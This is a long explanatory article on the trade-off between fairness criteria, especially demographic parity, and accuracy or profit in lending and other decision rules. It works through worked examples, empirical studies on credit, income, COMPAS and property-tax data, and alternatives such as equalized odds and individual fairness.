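Menon and Williamson derive the best rule of this kind. Each person's threshold depends on the probability that they belong to each group, estimated from their other features. For demographic parity, the threshold is an average of the two group thresholds in the formula above, weighted by these probabilities. The value of t must be recalculated because the rule now uses estimates of group membership.

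Suppose the group thresholds are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and two members of group B each score 0.5. The first lives and shops in ways more typical of group A, so the model estimates an 80% chance that she belongs to it. Her threshold is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the lender refuses her. The model estimates a 20% chance that the second belongs to group A, so his threshold is 0.38 and he gets the loan.

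If the features reveal everyone's group with certainty, the rule is identical to one that sets a separate threshold for each of the two groups. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should then be no less legally suspect than a rule that uses group membership openly. If the features reveal nothing about the group, the correction disappears because any rule based on them already satisfies demographic parity.

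The side effects appear when features only partly reveal a person's group. Lipton and colleagues demonstrate them with simulated hiring data on 2,000 candidates. Past hiring depended only on work experience. The men had 11 years of experience on average, and the women had 5. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had no influence on hiring. A model without a fairness constraint relied on experience and predicted the hiring decisions with 96% accuracy, but it selected women at only 26% of the men's rate.

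Lipton and colleagues then applied an existing method that uses sex in training but not in decisions. It brought the women's selection rate to 105% of the men's, and accuracy fell to 74%. It did this by favouring long hair. Although the method was supposed to help women, the new rule rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the original model would have hired. It also accepted some long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before.

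Thresholds that depend openly on sex would not have had this effect. Women with more experience would always have ranked above women with less, and no woman could have lost a job because the threshold for women was lowered. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for the same pair of selection rates, group-specific thresholds are at least as accurate as any rule that can't use the group. They also point out that designers of a group-blind method have a reason to collect features that predict sex but have nothing to do with the job, because adding those features improves the method's performance.

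Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, study how much accuracy a group-blind rule loses when the lender also has limited data. Such a rule has to correct for a gap between groups using uncertain guesses about who belongs to which group. The correction may need to be very large, whereas in a group-aware rule its size stays bounded however strict the constraint becomes. They find that under very strict constraints, a group-blind rule can lose so much accuracy that it is useless for prediction. Their detailed results are for equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, but their general method also covers demographic parity.

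### Estimating and tuning the trade-off

The formula assumes the scores are the true probabilities, but in practice the lender has to estimate both the scores and the thresholds from past cases. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, show that when parity requires moving the thresholds, estimating them can add error beyond that from estimating the scores. They also give a method whose error shrinks as fast as possible as the amount of data grows.

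A rule that satisfies parity on past applicants may also violate it on new ones. Hou and Zhang therefore aim for a smaller difference in the available data than the one permitted. This safety margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so four times the data about halves it. The margin guarantees that the rule stays within the permitted difference with a chosen probability, whatever the distribution of the data, as long as the permitted difference isn't too small.

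The recent paper *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* extends the thresholds to several characteristics at once, such as sex and race.

That paper (2025) adjusts each person's threshold by a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group, and its method can limit either the difference or the ratio of selection rates. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives the best rule for more than two outcomes, with or without access to group membership. The rule adjusts the score of each possible outcome and picks the highest, breaking ties at random.

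A lender may also want to satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, start from a trained model and find which combinations of true and false positive rates it can achieve in each group. They choose the most accurate combination that approximately satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision, then reach it by randomizing between thresholds while changing as few decisions as possible.

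Other methods build the constraint into training. It is hard to train a model by directly minimising its number of errors, because most small adjustments to the model leave that number unchanged, so programmers use a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) studies when minimising a surrogate loss leads to the most accurate rule under a fairness constraint.

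In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the lowest possible error for each permitted difference between groups. They use only a list of scores and group labels, so they need neither the applicants' features nor a new model. A developer can compare a method's results with these estimates to see how much the method could still improve.

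In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, the estimated curve lay below the error of nearly every method they compared. The exception was MIFPO, an earlier procedure for computing the trade-off, whose curve for demographic parity was usually even lower. They explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which real rules may be unable to reach. Their own estimate depends on the quality of the scores and applies only to rules that can use group membership.

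A regulator may tighten the permitted difference after a company has deployed its model, when retraining would be expensive. The company could adjust the thresholds of an ordinary model instead, but this can lose more accuracy than necessary because the model wasn't trained with parity in mind. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) train a model once so that it will respond well to later adjustments.

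Their method relies on the lender being able to undo the reversals that add the most errors first when parity is relaxed. In the four-band example, these are the decisions about people who score 0.9 in group A and 0.1 in group B, and undoing each one avoids 0.8 errors on average. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model to move scores between one half and the full-parity threshold closer to that threshold, while keeping the predictions accurate, so that a small relaxation recovers more accuracy. On all four of their datasets, this gave a better overall trade-off between accuracy and parity than adjusting an ordinary model's thresholds, though training took somewhat longer. The method so far handles only two groups and yes-or-no outcomes.

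## How much accuracy or profit has demographic parity cost on real data?

Demographic parity lowered the invented lender's accuracy by 9 percentage points. On real data, measured losses range from about 1 point of accuracy to 30% of a lender's profit, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to measure.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues made the best-known measurement in 2016. They used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for people in four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. A person counted as a defaulter if any of their debts became 90 days overdue within the next 18 to 24 months.

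The researchers did not have a real lender's accounts. They imagined one that makes money on borrowers at a given score as long as at least 82% of them do not default. That is the rate at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. With this break-even rate, one default cancels the profit on about 4.6 good loans. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

| Rule | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
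|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | None | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Demographic parity cost the lender 30.2% of its profit, more than four times as much as equal opportunity did. Under the maximum-profit and race-blind thresholds, black people who would not default had a much harder time getting loans than others who would not default. Under demographic parity they had an easier time than the others, as creditworthy applicants in group B did in the four-band example.

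Equalized odds was instead expensive because the scores predicted default less accurately for the minority groups than for white people, and this constraint prevents the lender from benefiting from its better information about any one group.

### Why profit is not accuracy

A 30% fall in profit can come with a very different fall in accuracy, as the lender with four score bands shows. Suppose first that each repaid loan earns it $500 and each default costs it $500, so it breaks even when half its borrowers repay. Then suppose that a repaid loan earns $180 and a default costs $820, which gives the 82% break-even rate of the credit-score study.

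| | Break-even at 50% | Break-even at 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without parity | 84% | 82% |
| Accuracy with parity | 75% | 67% |
| Expected profit without parity | $290,000 | $54,000 |
| Expected profit with parity | $200,000 | $24,000 |
| Share of profit kept | 69% | 44% |

The applicants and their scores are the same in both columns. When defaults are expensive, the lender approves only people who score 0.9, which gives selection rates of 52.5% in group A and 15% in group B. Approving someone in group B who scores 0.6 would lose $220 on average, while refusing someone in group A who scores 0.9 gives up $80. The cheapest way to reach parity is therefore to cut group A's selection rate to 15%, which gives group B no additional loans.

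If a lender lost so little on defaults that it made money even on people who score 0.1, it would approve everyone, and parity would not reduce its profit. Hardt and colleagues therefore plot the profit under each rule for a range of break-even rates, and the 69.8% figure applies to one of those rates.

The 69.8% figure also depends on what counts as a default. At a score of 620, about 18% of people default on some account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader outcome because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly. This was reasonable for comparing criteria, but it makes 69.8% a poor forecast of what a bank would earn under demographic parity.

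### Accuracy on standard datasets

Most later studies report accuracy. Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on the Adult dataset, about 45,000 records from the 1994 US census that researchers use to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In these records, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a base-rate gap of 19.7 points.

They trained a neural network to predict income while a second network, called an adversary, tried to guess each person's sex from the first network's internal representation of the data. Training penalised the first network when the adversary guessed well, which pushed it to discard information about sex. Zhao and Gordon then raised the weight of this penalty in steps:

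| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 84.3% | 18.9 points | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 19.0 points | 27.8% |
| 1 | 83.8% | 11.3 points | 28.6% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 points | 29.5% |
| 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 points | 36.0% |

With a weight of 5, the network closed most of the gap and lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. A perfect predictor would have lost about 5.4 points to reach the same gap. The network lost less because its predictions for many people were already uncertain, as the four-band lender's were.

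The final steps towards parity can't account for most of the 3.5-point loss of accuracy in the last row. Changing the predictions for 0.4% of the women would have closed the same 0.4 points of the gap, and even if every change had created an error, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.13 points. The network presumably lost more because such a heavy penalty made it discard information about income along with information about sex. A measured loss of accuracy can therefore be due to the method as much as to the criterion.

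Accuracy on this dataset also has a high floor. A rule that predicts that nobody earns $50,000 is right about 75% of the time, and it satisfies demographic parity because it selects no men and no women. Parity therefore can't lower the best rule's accuracy by more than about 9 points here, even if the resulting predictions are useless. The 0.9-point loss is still small compared with that maximum, but the 4.4-point loss in the last row is half of the network's accuracy gain over the rule that selects nobody.

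Jiang and Dobriban provide more recent figures from 2025 for two other datasets. COMPAS contains records of American criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, so here a positive prediction is unwelcome. ACSIncome is a much larger income dataset drawn from the American Community Survey. The comparison included an existing method that adjusts a trained model to satisfy demographic parity alone, with a tolerance of 5 points. These are its averages over 50 random runs:

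| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2 | 68% | 67% | 28 points | 6 points |
| ACSIncome | 5 | 79% | 78% | 25 points | 6 points |

The published figures are rounded, so each loss could be anywhere from just above zero to just under 2 points. On COMPAS, accuracy also varied by about a point between runs. Still, neither dataset shows a loss close to the 30% in the credit-score study.

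Gaps between groups in other measures also changed. On COMPAS, the gap in true positive rates fell from 27 points to 4, but the gap in precision grew from 7 points to 15. On ACSIncome, it grew from 23 points to 35. When Jiang and Dobriban used their own method to limit the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision all at once, accuracy fell to 61% on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome. A version with access to the test answers reached at most 62% and 69%, so the loss was not due to a poor method.

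All of these results leave some gap in selection rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an evaluation across eight domains, treats a gap below 10 points as broadly acceptable but notes that this is a convention among researchers, not a legal standard. All the adjusted models in both tables meet that convention except the two with the lightest penalties. But for an optimal rule, closing the last few points of the gap loses the most accuracy or profit per point, so a study that stops at a 6-point gap has not measured the full loss from exact parity.

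Exact parity is also hard to carry over to new people. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) predicts the incomes of Californian adults from the 2018 survey and adjusts the predictions to make their distributions more similar across racial groups. Even when the method is set to exact parity on the data used for the adjustment, a gap between groups can remain on data held back for testing.

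### Studies that find little or no trade-off

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, challenge the "commonly held belief" that fairness requires a trade-off with accuracy. They adjusted trained models to reduce disparities in several public-policy problems. They reported that fairness improved substantially in every setting "without sacrificing accuracy" (quoted in Healthcare IT News). The result held for different amounts of resources and for protected groups of different relative sizes.

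According to Dai and Xiao's *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the study reduced disparities in recall with virtually no loss of precision. Recall is the true positive rate, so the study tested equal opportunity rather than demographic parity. "Accuracy" here means precision, the share of selected people who were correctly selected.

When the four-band lender reversed only its borderline decisions, its accuracy fell by 2 points. Its true positive rates were then almost equal, at 79% in group A and 78% in group B. Its selection rates were still 17.5 points apart, and closing that gap lowered accuracy by another 7 points. The reported loss from making this lender fair would therefore be 2 points if fairness meant nearly equal true positive rates, but 9 points if it meant equal selection rates.

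Dai and Xiao similarly conclude from the literature that criteria like demographic parity tend to reduce accuracy, while criteria based on error rates often reduce it only a little. They cite Hardt and colleagues as showing that equal opportunity and equalized odds involve a negligible loss of accuracy. The credit-score study reports profit instead, and its lender lost 7% under equal opportunity and 20% under equalized odds. Even criteria based on error rates can reduce profit substantially when a score works much better for some groups than for others.

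The loss is also small under a form of sufficiency that requires approvals and refusals to be equally reliable in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports an experiment on ACSIncome in which the groups' differences in both kinds of reliability typically fell below 1 point, and accuracy was less than 1 point below that of the unconstrained model. This held when the method used at least a tenth of the data set aside for adjusting the scores. The method doesn't require equal selection rates, so the experiment doesn't measure the loss from requiring them.

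### Property taxes

The largest study on this side is *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), which covers American property taxes and uses data on 26 million home sales between 2018 and 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. Local assessors estimate each home's value, and the owner's tax depends on the estimate. If assessors overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Economists call such a tax regressive, and Smith and colleagues measure fairness by how regressive the assessments are.

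Researchers built two models to predict sale prices in each county. One used three characteristics of a property, such as its size and year of construction, and the other used every characteristic available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

Smith and colleagues then tested whether public census data about neighbourhoods could improve on the assessments that counties use. Accuracy and fairness changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of them, and the other 9 showed a trade-off.

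Accuracy and fairness improve together because a model with little data on a house estimates a price close to the average, which is too high for a cheap house and too low for an expensive one. Better data spread the estimates out, making them more accurate and less regressive. A perfect assessor would value every home at its sale price, and its assessments would be perfectly fair by this measure.

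Demographic parity, by contrast, would require an assessor to assign the same distribution of values to homes owned by different racial groups. If one group's homes sell for more than another's, a perfectly accurate assessor would fail this requirement. Smith and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that enforcing demographic parity or equalized odds in classification often reduces accuracy.

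Their experiments also add information, whereas the experiments on Adult and COMPAS add a constraint. Adding a constraint without new information can't raise the accuracy of the best possible rule, but better information can, and it may also reduce an unfair gap. The study is therefore good evidence that an organisation with a crude model should collect better data before it worries about trade-offs. Many assessors are in this position, since only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used regression-based models. Smith and colleagues caution that trade-offs may be more common where assessments are already close to the best achievable.

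Even in this setting, greater accuracy does not guarantee greater fairness. Owners can appeal an assessment that is too high, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes did so at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for expensive homes, so they can make the tax more regressive.

### What limits the evidence

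Many of the datasets are old or small. Adult dates from 1994 and the credit scores from 2003. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) still tests its method on Adult, along with 5,278 COMPAS records and German Credit, which has 1,000 people. If a researcher holds back 300 of them for testing, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Comparing two rules on the same 300 people reduces the noise, but a 1-point loss of accuracy would still be hard to detect.

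Results from the same dataset may not be comparable either. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* compares African-American with Caucasian defendants in COMPAS, while Sakata and Fukuchi compare Caucasian defendants with everyone else, which changes the base rates and the gap. Sakata and Fukuchi also summarise each method's trade-off as an area on a rescaled graph, which is useful for ranking methods but doesn't show how many points of accuracy a lender would lose under parity.

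Every accuracy figure is calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. In CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 face photographs used by Sakata and Fukuchi, the task is to predict whether a photograph is labelled "Attractive", so accuracy means agreement with whoever labelled the photographs. The COMPAS records can include only offences that came to the attention of the authorities. Hardt and colleagues warn that outcome measurements may be unreliable or biased, in which case the measured loss of accuracy from parity is wrong too.

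Lending data also lack outcomes for refused applicants, who matter most to the calculation because demographic parity might require the lender to approve them. The credit-score study partly avoids this problem by counting defaults on any account, but a person's record on other debts may be a poor guide to how they would handle a new loan. The COMPAS data have a similar problem because defendants who spend the two-year follow-up period in jail have little opportunity to reoffend.

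Smith and colleagues had prices only for homes that sold, so they compared these with all assessed homes and found no significant differences in the main characteristics. They also reweighted the sales in ten randomly chosen counties to make up for neighbourhoods where few homes sell, which changed the direction of the results in only one case.

The income datasets don't have this gap, since a survey can record every respondent's income. But nobody was using these predictions to make decisions about the respondents, so the datasets contain no information about how much a wrong prediction would harm them or anyone else.

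## Which fairness criteria were proposed instead?

Demographic parity can reduce accuracy, and a decision-maker can satisfy it and still treat people unfairly. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, and a perfect predictor would satisfy most of them.

### Unfair rules that satisfy demographic parity

Dwork and colleagues describe three ways in which a rule can select every group at the same rate and still be unfair. The first can happen without bad intent. Suppose a minority steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the majority does the opposite. A company that knows only the majority's customs looks for talent among people who studied economics. It hires from both groups at the same rate, but gets the more talented members of the majority and the less talented members of the minority. It could have avoided this mistake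 by taking group membership into account and looking for engineers in the minority.

In the second case, which Dwork and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision-maker deliberately selects unqualified members of a group and later cites their poor record as a reason to avoid the group. A careless decision-maker can get the same result by choosing at random. Suppose the lender with four score bands approves 45% of each group. In group A, it approves 450 people who score 0.9, and 90% repay. In group B, it approves 450 people at random, and only 30% repay. If it had chosen the highest scorers in group B too, 54% would have repaid. Both ways of choosing from group B satisfy demographic parity, but random selection makes the group look like a much worse risk than it is.

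The third case is subset targeting. An advertiser shows a product to equal shares of two groups, but picks people in one group who are likely to want it and people in the other who are very unlikely to. Nearly all the customers then come from the first group. Dwork and colleagues also point out that an advertiser could reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else while singling out those who have AIDS.

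### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues' own proposal compares individuals. It starts from a measure of how different any two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The decision rule may involve chance, so each person has some probability of approval. For every pair of people x and y, the rule must satisfy

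|chance of approval for x − chance of approval for y| ≤ difference between x and y

If two applicants differ by 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. The decision-maker may choose whichever rule best serves its own interests among those that satisfy this condition, and can find it using linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

The condition rules out sharp thresholds unless the measure puts people on either side of the threshold far apart. If the measure is the difference between two applicants' scores, people who score 0.4 and 0.6 differ by 0.2, so their chances of a loan can differ by at most 20 percentage points. A 50% threshold would give them chances of 0% and 100%. The most accurate rule that meets the condition approves applicants in the four bands, from highest to lowest, with probabilities of 80%, 50%, 30% and 0%. Its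 error rate is 23%, compared with 16% for the 50% threshold. Individual fairness can therefore reduce accuracy too, and with this measure it does so even if there is only one group.

Treating similar people similarly also doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. In this example, the lender approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap the condition permits is the earth mover's distance between the two groups, calculated with the same measure of difference. Here that distance is 0.3, so the lender's 30-point gap is the largest allowed. If the two groups had similar members in similar proportions, the condition alone would bring their selection rates close together.

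Dwork and colleagues see dangers in dropping parity altogether when groups differ greatly. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, compared with one in ten of everyone else. It may be reasonable for a lender to offer people with low scores worse terms. But a lender that dislikes the minority could instead show everyone with a low score a hostile message, driving away nine-tenths of the minority and only a tenth of the majority while still treating people with similar scores alike.

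"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes fair affirmative action, which requires demographic parity but relaxes the similarity condition between groups. Roughly, it matches each member of one group with counterparts in the other, keeping the measured differences between them as small as possible, and gives that member the same chances as those counterparts. Within each group, similar people still get similar treatment, so a lender can't fill its quota with badly chosen applicants.

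The harder problem is finding the measure. Dwork and colleagues say that one of the most challenging aspects of their framework is justifying the assumption that such a measure is available. They imagine that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They note that lenders already use something similar in credit scores, as colleges do when they combine grades and test results. Machine learning may help to compare people within a group, but comparisons between groups may need human judgement. Asking experts about every pair would be impractical, since 2,000 applicants make almost two million pairs.

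Choosing the measure also settles much of the moral argument in advance. Someone who thinks low wages caused group B's low scores may say that its best applicants resemble group A's best applicants, even if their scores are lower. Someone else may disagree, and the condition doesn't determine who is right.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues looked for criteria that avoid this measure and use recorded outcomes instead. Their first criterion, equalized odds, requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. In symbols, for y = 1 and for y = 0,

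P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B)

Equal opportunity applies the equalized odds condition only to people with y = 1. If y = 1 means repaying a loan, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting one in every group, but that chance may differ between groups for people who would default.

A perfect predictor passes both tests whatever the base rates are, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group. Each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so it doesn't depend on how common that outcome is in the group. The lender in the first example fails both tests, but it could pass by making its predictions accurate enough.

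A lender can also satisfy both criteria by approving everyone or nobody, so satisfying them doesn't guarantee a useful rule. Equal opportunity also ignores how unqualified candidates are treated, which Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate with an extreme hiring example. An employer hires one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, but also hires 94 unqualified men and no unqualified women. This satisfies equal opportunity because the employer hires half of the qualified candidates in each group. For decisions that people want to avoid, such as dismissal or detention, Makhlouf and colleagues consider false positives the more serious error and recommend equalizing the false positive rate instead.

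### How to adjust a finished score

Both criteria can apply to an existing score without any retraining. At decision time, the method of Hardt and colleagues needs only each person's score and group, though setting it up requires past outcomes as well. It works with a curve for each group, usually called an ROC curve. As the lender lowers its threshold, it approves more people who would repay and more who would default. Each threshold gives one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The lender with four score bands has these points:

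| People approved | Group A: false positive rate | Group A: true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate | Group B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 13.1% | 78.75% | 2.1% | 45% |
| 0.6 and above | 23.1% | 88.75% | 7.9% | 65% |
| 0.4 and above | 38.1% | 95.4% | 16.4% | 78.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equal opportunity requires the lender to choose a point at the same height on each curve. Under the 50% rule, the heights are 88.75% and 65%. Reversing only the borderline decisions changes them to 78.75% and 78.3% and lowers accuracy by 2 points. To make the heights exactly equal, the lender would also refuse about three of the 525 people in group A who score 0.9, which adds about two expected errors.

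As Sakata and Fukuchi note, the most accurate rule under equal opportunity has a separate threshold for each group, as it does under demographic parity. If scores vary continuously, the lender doesn't need to approve anyone by lottery, because it can move each threshold until it approves the same share of the applicants who would repay in each group.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, and two thresholds usually can't achieve this because the curves may cross only where the error rates are poor, or not at all. Randomization makes more points available. If the lender tosses a coin to decide which of two thresholds to apply to each applicant, its rates fall, on average, halfway between the points for those thresholds. By varying the odds and the thresholds, it can reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal from 0% to 100%, which represents decisions made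 entirely by lottery. Where a curve bends inwards, randomization can also reach points above it, up to a straight line across the bend. The lender then looks for the best point it can reach for both groups.

In this example, that point has a true positive rate of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 16.4%. The lender reaches it for group B by approving the top three bands. It could do better on both rates for group A, so it has to make worse decisions about group A to match. One way is to refuse 30 of the 525 people who score 0.9, chosen by lottery, and approve 40 of the 100 who score 0.6. The overall error rate is then 18.8%.

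Those 30 refusals are hard to defend to the people refused, because the lender expects 27 of them to repay and approves others in the same group with lower scores. Hardt and colleagues accept this kind of loss because it gives the lender a reason to improve. Under equalized odds, the group with the lowest curve limits performance at each false positive rate, so better data about that group would help the lender in every group. A lender free to maximise profit might decide that a small group isn't worth understanding better, and creditworthy people in that group would lose out. Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker, who can reduce it.

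Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the original score is the best possible prediction from the available data, adjusting it afterwards can produce the best rule under either criterion, using only the score and the group. If the score is close to the best possible, the adjusted rule is close to the best fair rule. The rule may still perform poorly in absolute terms, and they recommend collecting better data first where possible. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes such adjustments as a standard tool for equalizing error rates, often as a first step before pursuing other goals.

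### Other group criteria

Some criteria are based on how often a given prediction turns out to be right. One is calibration within groups, which the four-band lender's scores satisfy because a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of repayment in either group. A perfect predictor also satisfies it if its outputs count as scores of 0 and 1. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a score that fails, the COMPAS score for criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, which didn't take sex into account. About 65% of men with a score of seven reoffended, but only about 55% of women did. A judge who interpreted the score the same way for everyone would have been too harsh on women. Correcting this requires using sex in the prediction.

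Scores can easily be calibrated and still be unfair. The earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants only by postcode, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If black and white applicants within each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still refuse creditworthy black applicants because they live in areas with many defaults, much as in the illegal practice of redlining. The imaginary lender could even give everyone in group B a score of 0.3. That score would be calibrated because 30% of them repay, but the 50% rule would then exclude all 300 people who would have repaid.

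Predictive parity requires equal precision, so that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in every group. Calibrated scores don't guarantee this. Under the 50% rule, the lender's precision is 85% in group A and 78% in group B, even though each score corresponds to the same probability of repayment in both. Group A's precision is higher because it has more people at 0.9, which raises the average score above the threshold. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* makes the general point that a single threshold can violate predictive parity even when the scores are the true probabilities.

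Accuracy parity, another alternative listed by Zhao and colleagues, requires equal error rates. Its weakness is that it adds the two kinds of error together. The 50% rule happens to satisfy it, since 16% of its decisions are wrong in both groups, but most of the mistakes in group A are loans to people who default, while most in group B are refusals of people who would have repaid. Equalized odds does not always bring equal accuracy when base rates differ, although Makhlouf and colleagues state that it does. Under the equalized-odds rule above, the error rates are 19.6% in group A and 18% in group B.

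Conditional statistical parity is the closest of these criteria to demographic parity. It requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. In a small invented hiring dataset, Makhlouf and colleagues compare men and women with the same education and experience. Among candidates with the lower qualifications, the program selects both men but only one of the two women, so it doesn't meet the criterion. Differences in education or experience could have justified different overall rates, but they can't justify this gap because these candidates have the same qualifications.

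Whether this criterion conflicts with accuracy depends mostly on which respects count as legitimate. A perfect predictor satisfies it only if the groups have equal base rates among the people being compared, so the chosen respects have to account for the whole base-rate gap. An employer could also choose respects that excuse a difference it wanted to keep, so Makhlouf and colleagues recommend leaving the choice to legal or subject experts.

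| Criterion | Does a perfect predictor pass? | Data needed | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Only if base rates are equal | Decisions and groups | Groups that would otherwise get few positive decisions |
| Similar treatment of similar people | Only if people with different outcomes count as entirely different | Chances of selection and a measure of difference | Anyone whose chances are much worse than a similar person's |
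| Equal opportunity | Yes | Decisions, groups and the records of people with positive outcomes, including those refused | People who would repay |
| Equalized odds | Yes | Decisions, groups and everyone's outcomes | People in any group with the same outcome |
| Calibration within groups | Yes | Scores, groups and outcomes | People whose group's scores would otherwise understate their chances, and users of the score |
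| Predictive parity | Yes | Groups and outcomes of the people selected | The lender, and groups held to a higher standard |
| Accuracy parity | Yes | Decisions, groups and everyone's outcomes | Groups about which the predictor makes more mistakes |
| Conditional statistical parity | Only if base rates are equal among people alike in the chosen respects | Decisions, groups and the chosen respects | Equally qualified people in different groups |

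The lender can check predictive parity using the loans it has made, but it can't check equal opportunity that way. Some of these criteria also conflict with each other when base rates differ, so a decision-maker can't simply adopt them all.

### Two situations with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit of their own criteria by describing two situations that have exactly the same statistics but that most people would judge differently.

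In the first, a lender knows something that reveals an applicant's group but is otherwise unrelated to repayment, such as the language spoken at home. It also knows the applicant's financial activity, which is related to the group only because the groups repay at different rates. The most accurate score combines the two, so an applicant loses points just for belonging to the group that repays less often, which looks like profiling. A score based on financial activity alone would satisfy equalized odds.

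In the second situation, the lender knows the applicant's wealth. Repayment depends only on wealth, and the groups differ in wealth. The most accurate score is wealth itself, so two equally wealthy applicants get the same score whatever their group. Many people would find this acceptable, but the score violates equalized odds. To satisfy that criterion, the lender would have to add or subtract points according to group.

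Hardt and colleagues choose numbers that make the two situations match. In both, about 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. In the group with the higher repayment rate, the most accurate scores cluster around 2 for people who repay and 0 for people who don't, with the same random spread. In the other group, the clusters are at 0 and −2. A higher score means a better chance of repayment, though the scores aren't probabilities. In the first situation, this pattern comes from adding 1 or −1 for the applicant's group, and in the second it comes from differences in wealth.

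An auditor who sees only scores, groups and outcomes therefore can't tell the situations apart. Changing the criterion doesn't help, because demographic parity, calibration and all the error rates use only this information. Hardt and colleagues show that even a table of all the features wouldn't be enough unless the auditor knew what the features meant or made assumptions about cause and effect.

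They conclude that violating equalized odds is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination, and that satisfying it isn't proof of fairness. They still think it reasonable to adjust the score in the wealth example. An uncertain score can be more strongly related to the group than the outcome is, and the adjustment removes that excess. It also gives the lender a reason to find better evidence than wealth about who will repay. These reasons support the adjustment, but they don't make the original score discriminatory.

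### Error rates and the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a different objection, which applies to fairness criteria based on error rates in general. They argue that a fair decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as well as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. This usually produces unequal error rates, because those rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on the threshold.

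The lender's 50% rule shows how this happens. Among people who would repay, 79% score 0.9 in group A but only 45% do in group B, where more of them score below the threshold. The rule's true positive rate is therefore higher in group A, even though it applies the same standard to both groups. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. How a decision-maker treats people close to the threshold reveals its standard, but an error rate also averages over people far from the threshold.

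Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the consequences with diabetes screening, using a survey of about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%). A proposed guideline would screen anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, which covers 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Most people who get screened don't have diabetes, so the false positive rates are close to these figures, at 79% and 67%.

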